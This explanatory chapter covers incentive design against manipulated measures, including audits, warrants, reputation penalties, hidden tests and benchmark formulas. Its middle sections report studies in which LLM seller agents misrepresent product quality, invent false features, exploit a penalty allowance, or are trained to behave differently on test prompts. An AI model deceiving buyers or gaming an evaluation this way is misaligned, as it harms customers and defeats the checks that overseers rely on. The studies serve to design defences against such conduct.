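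### Giving the grade less weight

In the illustrative worked model, the association can make grades more informative by lowering β, the payment for each extra point, so that both agents push less. But if β is too low, good loads earn hardly more than bad ones. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik analyse this trade-off for a single manipulating agent. Their argument also applies to two opposed agents, because only the difference between their gaming abilities affects the grade.

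Suppose again that q, g_S and g_B are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that the two abilities have the same average. The association sets the fixed amount c so that payments are right on average. A payment can then be wrong in two ways. It reflects only a share β of any difference in quality, and it includes β times the net push, which is itself proportional to β. The expected squared error is

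(1 − β)² + 2β⁴.

The table splits this error into two parts, as Frankel and Kartik do. One part would remain even if the association read the grades as well as possible. The other comes from giving the grades too much or too little weight.

| Weight on the grade (β) | Error from lost information | Error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.042 | 0.375 |
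| 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2 |

An association that only responds to behaviour melts a sample of loads, estimates how much quality each extra point of grade predicts, and sets β, the amount it pays per point, to that estimate. The estimate is 1/(1 + 2β²), so the association stops adjusting when β reaches about 0.59, where the two are equal.

If the association instead commits to β = 0.5, the error falls from 0.41 to 0.375. A weight of 0.59 is the best for the current grades, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm on its own. But a lower weight makes the agents push less, which immediately makes the grades more informative. The agents also spend about 28% less on pushing at 0.5, because their spending is proportional to β².

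When only the seller pushes, the corresponding weights are 0.68 and 0.59, so adding a buyer of unpredictable ability is a reason to rely on the grade less. But the best committed weight is never very far below the weight at which a responsive reader settles. Frankel and Kartik find that it is always at least 79% of that weight if quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated.

Their advice can reverse if the reader also values gaming ability, as a college might value the work ethic behind a student's exam preparation. In their one-agent example, if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the reader wants to predict, the reader should give the data more weight than a responsive reader would.

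### Why the lower weight is hard to keep

Once the association has committed to a weight of 0.5 and the agents push less, each extra point of grade predicts two thirds of a point of quality, but the association credits it with only half a point. Raising the weight to two thirds would cut the error from 0.375 to 0.333 if the agents carried on as before. But they would push harder, and the error would rise to 0.51. Further updates would bring the weight back down to 0.59.

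To keep the lower weight, the association has to exempt it from automatic retraining or write it into a long-term contract. A simple formula helps because the yard and the mill can check that the association is keeping its promise. In slides on their paper, Frankel and Kartik note that more complicated rules would typically be more accurate but are harder to verify and commit to.

Competition makes commitment harder still. If a hundred mills read the same grades, one mill that gives the grades less weight has almost no effect on how hard the yards push them. It gets the same muddled grades as its rivals but makes worse use of them. It also pays less than they do for the highest-graded loads, so yards will sell those loads elsewhere. Frankel and Kartik make this point about banks that use credit scores, and suggest that accuracy might improve if a government intervened or the readers colluded.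 A trade association could do this for the mills by binding all its members to one formula.

Honest yards with good scrap earn less under the lower weight. At β = 0.5, a load two points better than average earns only one extra unit of payment. A yard that sorts carefully may decide the work no longer pays.

### Random audits

Audits let the association keep a high reward for quality, and unlike downcoding every claim, they don't reduce an honest seller's payment. But a buyer who decides when to audit has to consider the cost. Suppose a seller gains 1 by cheating undetected, and an audit turns that gain into a loss of 4. An audit costs the buyer 1 and saves it 5 if the seller cheated, perhaps by keeping a contaminated load out of the furnace. Any fine goes to the trade association. The table gives the seller's payoff first.

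| | Buyer audits | Buyer doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Seller cheats | −4, −1 | +1, −5 |
| Seller is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer always audits, nobody cheats, and the audits are a waste of money. If the buyer never audits, cheating pays. In equilibrium each side randomises so that the other has nothing to gain by changing. With an audit rate of a, cheating earns the seller

(1 − a) − 4a = 1 − 5a,

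which is zero when a = 20%. If the seller cheats with probability p, an audit saves the buyer 5p on average and costs 1, so the buyer is indifferent when p is also 20%.

Now suppose the association raises the seller's loss from 4 to 8. The seller is indifferent when 1 − 9a = 0, so the buyer needs to audit only one load in nine. The buyer's own costs and savings haven't changed, so cheating stays at 20%. Cheating that nobody detects even rises, from 16% of loads to nearly 18%. *A bigger fine makes the buyer audit less instead of making the seller cheat less.*

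Fixing the audit rate in advance changes this. At a rate of 21% with the original fine, cheating loses money on average, so a seller who believes the promise never cheats. The buyer then spends 0.21 per load on audits. In the equilibrium without a promise, audits and undetected cheating together cost it 1 per load. With the doubled fine, a rate of 12% is enough. Once every seller is honest, each audit looks unnecessary, so the buyer is tempted to break its promise, as was the reader who promised a lower weight. If the association draws loads by lot and bills the buyer for every audit, the buyer can't quietly stop auditing.

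Giving the buyer the extra fine of 4 would also reduce cheating. An audit that finds cheating would then save the buyer 9 instead of 5, and cheating would fall to one load in nine. But the mill's agent would profit from reporting violations that never happened. The larger the buyer's share of the fine, the more an honest yard needs an independent auditor.

### Warrants that buyers can claim

In some markets, buyers find out whether a claim is true by using the product, so they don't have to guess when to inspect. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy for such markets. A seller can back a claim with a *warrant*, a deposit that it forfeits to the buyer if the claim proves false.

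Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. High-quality products cost $4 to make and low-quality ones $2, but buyers paid $8 for anything advertised as high quality. An honest high-quality sale therefore earned the seller $4 and a dishonest one $6, while the deceived buyer lost $4. The warrant on a high-quality claim was $8, and challenging it cost the buyer $1. A seller who lost a challenge had a net loss of $2.

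Lei and colleagues calculate that lying under a warrant stops being worthwhile once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the false claims. Buyers had good reason to challenge all of them, because they knew the true quality by then and each challenge earned them $7. The table compares markets with and without warrants, averaged over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
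| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Low-quality products sold as high quality | 46 | 14 |

The improvement is large, but it probably depends on the sellers' restraint. Buyers could afford every product and bought them all, so neither a bad rating nor a missing warrant reduced a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have lied about everything and attached no warrants. In the market with ratings only, about 13% of sales were dishonest, so GPT-4o was much more honest than its incentives encouraged it to be. Agents trained to maximise profit might not show the same restraint. Lei and colleagues show that warrants can keep such agents honest if buyers refuse to buy any product that is claimed to be high quality but has no warrant.

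Lei and colleagues also sent the sellers messages about financial pressure. With warrants, there were no dishonest sales when the messages described rising platform fees, an average of one per run when they described debts, and 8 when they described a price war, compared with 9.8 in the market without warrants. They suggest that thin profit margins weaken the protection. But the platform fixed all prices, so the messages could change only what sellers believed about their margins. The results also varied a lot between runs.

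The buyers couldn't cheat in this experiment, because a challenge succeeded only if the claim was false. In the scrap trade, the mill would melt the load and report how much steel it recovered, so its agent would gain by understating the amount and claiming the deposit. An independent laboratory would have to settle disputes.

### Penalties based on complaints

Many platforms can't establish which claims are false and see only how many customers complain. For this situation, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty that lowers a seller's reputation by

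c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The rule ignores complaints up to the allowance τ, to protect honest sellers from mistaken complaints. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is 7.5%, an honest seller normally gets no penalty, and a seller with 10% complaints is penalised for the 2.5 percentage points above the allowance. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check these sellers' claims less and so complain less about each lie. They set λ to 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero at the same complaint rate.

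The researchers used four language models and product records from real brands to simulate markets of 30 sellers. The platform never saw the full records, but the researchers used them to identify features the sellers had invented. Merely telling the sellers to be honest worked poorly. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features they added were false.

Honest sellers lost 9% of their sales under a strong flat penalty with no allowance for mistaken complaints, 4% under three established reputation rules, and none under the new penalty. The new penalty also had the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers for all four models.

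The penalty alone barely changed what dishonest sellers wrote, although it reduced their sales. They became more honest only when the agent also received a note to reconsider its recent behaviour after its reputation fell. Together, the penalty and this note, when kept in memory, reduced the share of false features by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones, compared with an unrelated note and no penalty. A platform can impose the penalty, but the seller decides whether its agent gets the note. An agent that learns from its own sales might connect its false claims to the lost sales without a note.

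Yang and colleagues also told the language models acting as sellers to exploit the allowance by lying just enough to stay below it, but the models misjudged the limit. Between 47% and 77% of the features they added were false, and they misled 24–35% of buyers despite the penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfect strategist would mislead only about 2%, because it would have to lie very little to avoid a penalty. A seller that is better at gaming this rule may therefore do less harm. If mistaken complaints were four times as common, the platform would need a larger allowance, and a perfect strategist would mislead 12.5% of buyers.

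Yang and colleagues leave buyers that learn and sellers that collude to future work. A buyer's agent could file false complaints to get refunds, and a rival seller's agent could file them to damage a competitor. If another 5% of buyers complained dishonestly, an honest seller's complaint rate would rise from 5% to about 10%, well above the allowance. Buyers also won't complain about lies they never discover, and somebody who buys a shirt falsely labelled organic may never find out.

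### Hidden tests

A platform that can run the product can test it without waiting for complaints. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such testing for a market in fine-tuned language models, where buyers want a model with a writing style close to the one they need. Each seller reports its model's style as a list of numbers. The platform then gives the model prompts the seller hasn't seen and measures the style of its answers.

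The seller's payment depends on how well its claim matches the measurement. If style were a single number, with a claim of r and a measurement of y, the score would be

2ry − r².

Suppose the model's true style is 0.6 and the measurement is right on average. An honest claim then scores 0.36 on average, while a claim of 0.8 or 0.4 scores 0.32. In general, a false claim lowers the average score by the square of its distance from the true value. The platform adds a bonus to each payment equal to 0.6 times the score times the price. For a $10 model, the honest seller receives an average of $12.16 per sale, and a seller that claims 0.8 receives $11.92.

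Honesty is still not always the seller's best strategy, because the false claim may attract more buyers. If additional sales cost the seller nothing, the claim of 0.8 earns more than honesty once it raises sales by slightly more than 2%. Shen and colleagues prove the general version of this condition. They reduce the incentive to exaggerate by showing buyers the average of the claim and the measurement, so an exaggeration of 0.2 changes what buyers see by only 0.1.

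In their main simulation, 40% of sellers were willing to misreport. Buyers and sellers together achieved 96.3% of the gains possible with perfect information, compared with 85.5% when buyers relied on unverified claims. In a smaller test with real models, buyers' further training took an average of 366 steps instead of 400. The researchers consider this 8.5% saving the best evidence of practical benefit, although the confidence interval runs from 1% to 16%.

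Noisy tests can hurt honest sellers. In the simulation, 32% of sellers, including honest ones with unlucky measurements, lost money when there was no limit on how far a bad score could reduce a payment, and none lost money when there was one.

The more serious weakness is that a seller can train its model to behave differently on the test prompts. The market achieved 80.6% of the possible gains when sellers partly controlled the measurement, and 68.9% when they controlled it completely, which is less than it achieved with unverified claims in the main simulation. Coalitions of sellers who coordinated their claims also did damage, and Shen and colleagues prove nothing about honesty in either case. A platform would have to keep its prompts secret and make them so similar to ordinary use that a model can't distinguish the two.

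### Means and medians

Changing how the measure combines reports can also reduce the damage from exaggeration, for example by using the median instead of the mean. Suppose five dealers report prices of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. The mean and median are both 100. If the highest dealer reports 152 instead, the mean rises to 110 and the median stays at 100. But a small exaggeration near the middle can move the median more than the mean. If the middle dealer reports 101 instead of 100, the median rises by 1 and the mean by only 0.2.

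Which benchmark is harder to manipulate therefore depends on what makes a price expensive to change. The table shows the lowest cost of raising the benchmark from 100 to 102 if one manipulator can change any of the five original prices.

| Cost of altering prices | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The square of each change | 20 | 5 |
| 1 for each price altered, whatever the change | 1 | 2 |

Under the first kind of cost, the cheapest way to move the mean is to raise all five prices by 2, while moving the median requires raising only the 100 and the 101. Under the second, a manipulator can move the mean by raising one price by 10 but must change two prices to move the median.

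Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, proves a general version of this result. Among benchmarks that return the midpoint of any symmetric set of prices, the mean is the most expensive to manipulate when the cost depends only on the size of each change, and the median is the most expensive when the cost depends only on the number of prices altered. When the cost depends on both, he finds that the best choice is a *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest prices before averaging, but he proves this only when all honest prices are the same.

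This may explain why traditional financial benchmarks often use means while price feeds on blockchains often use medians. On a blockchain, each transaction carries a fee that doesn't depend on its size. Large sums can depend on these feeds too. Hernando-Veciana describes a trader who spent $10 million manipulating the price feed of the platform Mango Markets, then borrowed more than $116 million against the inflated collateral and defaulted.

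Hernando-Veciana considers only one manipulator. With two opposed camps, the number of reports on each side becomes important. Suppose the true price is 100, two sellers report 150, two buyers report 90 and a neutral dealer reports 100. The mean is 116, because the sellers exaggerate more, but the median is 100. If the neutral dealer is replaced by a third seller and the reports are 110, 110, 110, 90 and 90, the mean is 102 and the median is 110. *The median protects against unequal gaming ability when the camps have equal numbers, but it gives a majority complete control.*

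For a load of scrap, the contract could take the median of three assays, one each from the yard, the mill and an independent laboratory. If the yard always reports too high and the mill too low, the median is the laboratory's figure, and neither side can gain by exaggerating more. But the two parties' assays then add no information, somebody has to pay the laboratory for every load, and any error it makes changes the price.

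### Weighting trades by size

A benchmark can instead use actual trades, which cost money to distort. Duffie and Dworczak ask how much weight each trade should get. Their administrator estimates an asset's true value as

f(s₁)X₁ + f(s₂)X₂ + … + f(s_n)X_n,

where X is the price of a trade, s is its size and f(s) is the weight for that size. Each trader privately knows how much it gains or loses when the benchmark moves, and can trade at a distorted price to move it. Some traders want a higher benchmark and others a lower one, so the model includes pushes in both directions. The administrator wants the smallest average squared error.

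Very small trades should get almost no weight, because distorting their prices is cheap. Duffie and Dworczak cite a reported strategy in which oil traders offered a small amount at a loss to lower the published price, then bought shiploads at the lower published price. The weight should rise with trade size and then level off for large trades, because a trader who makes an unusually large trade may have an especially strong reason to manipulate the benchmark.

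A trader can exploit that flat section by splitting a large trade into smaller ones. Suppose the weight rises in proportion to size up to 100 tonnes and then stops rising. A single trade of 400 tonnes counts as 100, but four trades of 100 tonnes count as 400. If the administrator can't detect or prevent this splitting, the best linear benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which gives each tonne the same weight however traders divide their trades. In a 2021 version of the paper, Duffie and Dworczak also identify the only linear benchmark that resists a certain form of collusion.

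The most accurate benchmark usually leaves some manipulation in place. The weights that best discourage manipulation may ignore too much useful data, just as a β of zero would stop the yard and the mill from pushing but make the grade useless. No choice of weights can prevent manipulation entirely when the gains from moving the benchmark are large relative to the cost of distorting trades and to the number and size of those trades.

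LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, was in this position. Duffie and Dworczak cite an estimate that contracts worth $200 trillion depended on it, while the loans it was supposed to measure were few by comparison. In such cases, choosing a benchmark with a busier underlying market may help more than improving the formula. Duffie and Dworczak didn't analyse medians, and noted that nobody knew how accurate a median would be in a setting like theirs. Hernando-Veciana's later work compares the cost of manipulating benchmarks, so it doesn't answer that question either.

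### What noise, secrecy and revision cost honest parties

Adding random noise to a measure makes pushing less rewarding, but honest parties then depend partly on luck. In the worked model, a responsive association settles on a weight of 0.59 without noise and 0.5 when the noise has a variance of 0.5. The agents push less, as they would if the association had committed to 0.5. But the payment now includes the noise, and its expected squared error rises from 0.41 to 0.5. In this model, more noise always makes payments less accurate.

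Noise can be more useful when the payment jumps at a threshold. In the earlier example, the bonus of 0.5 for loads graded 3 or higher gives the two agents reason to fight over a load whose true quality is exactly 3. If the association instead draws the threshold at random between 2 and 4 after the agents have finished, each extra point of grade raises the chance of the bonus by 50 percentage points, so it is worth 0.25. With gaming abilities of 1, each agent pushes by 0.25, the pushes cancel, and each side spends only about 0.03. The drawback is that some yards lose bonuses they would have received. For example, a yard with a load of quality 3.5, which clearly deserved the bonus under the old rule, now misses out a quarter of the time.

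Keeping the formula secret also makes pushing harder, but mainly for small firms. Suppose the mill's software secretly adds 0.3 to the grade of any load photographed in sunlight, and other influences on the grade have a standard deviation of 1. A yard that photographs 200 loads in sunlight and 200 in shade can estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to detect it. A yard with eight of each has a standard error of 0.5 and will probably learn nothing. Secrecy therefore increases the differences in gaming ability that muddle the grades. It also makes it hard for an honest yard to challenge a mistake or find out which improvements the mill would pay for.

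Frequent revision makes old tricks useless, but it can also make honest investments unprofitable. Suppose a sorting machine costs €60,000 and earns a yard €20,000 a year through better grades. Under a stable formula, it pays for itself in three years. If there is an even chance after each year that a revision will stop rewarding what the machine does, it earns only €40,000 in total on average, and the yard won't buy it. A trick that takes an afternoon to learn can still be worthwhile under the same schedule. The association can reduce this problem by regularly changing the cameras' positions and the loads it audits, while promising to keep paying for the amount of usable steel.
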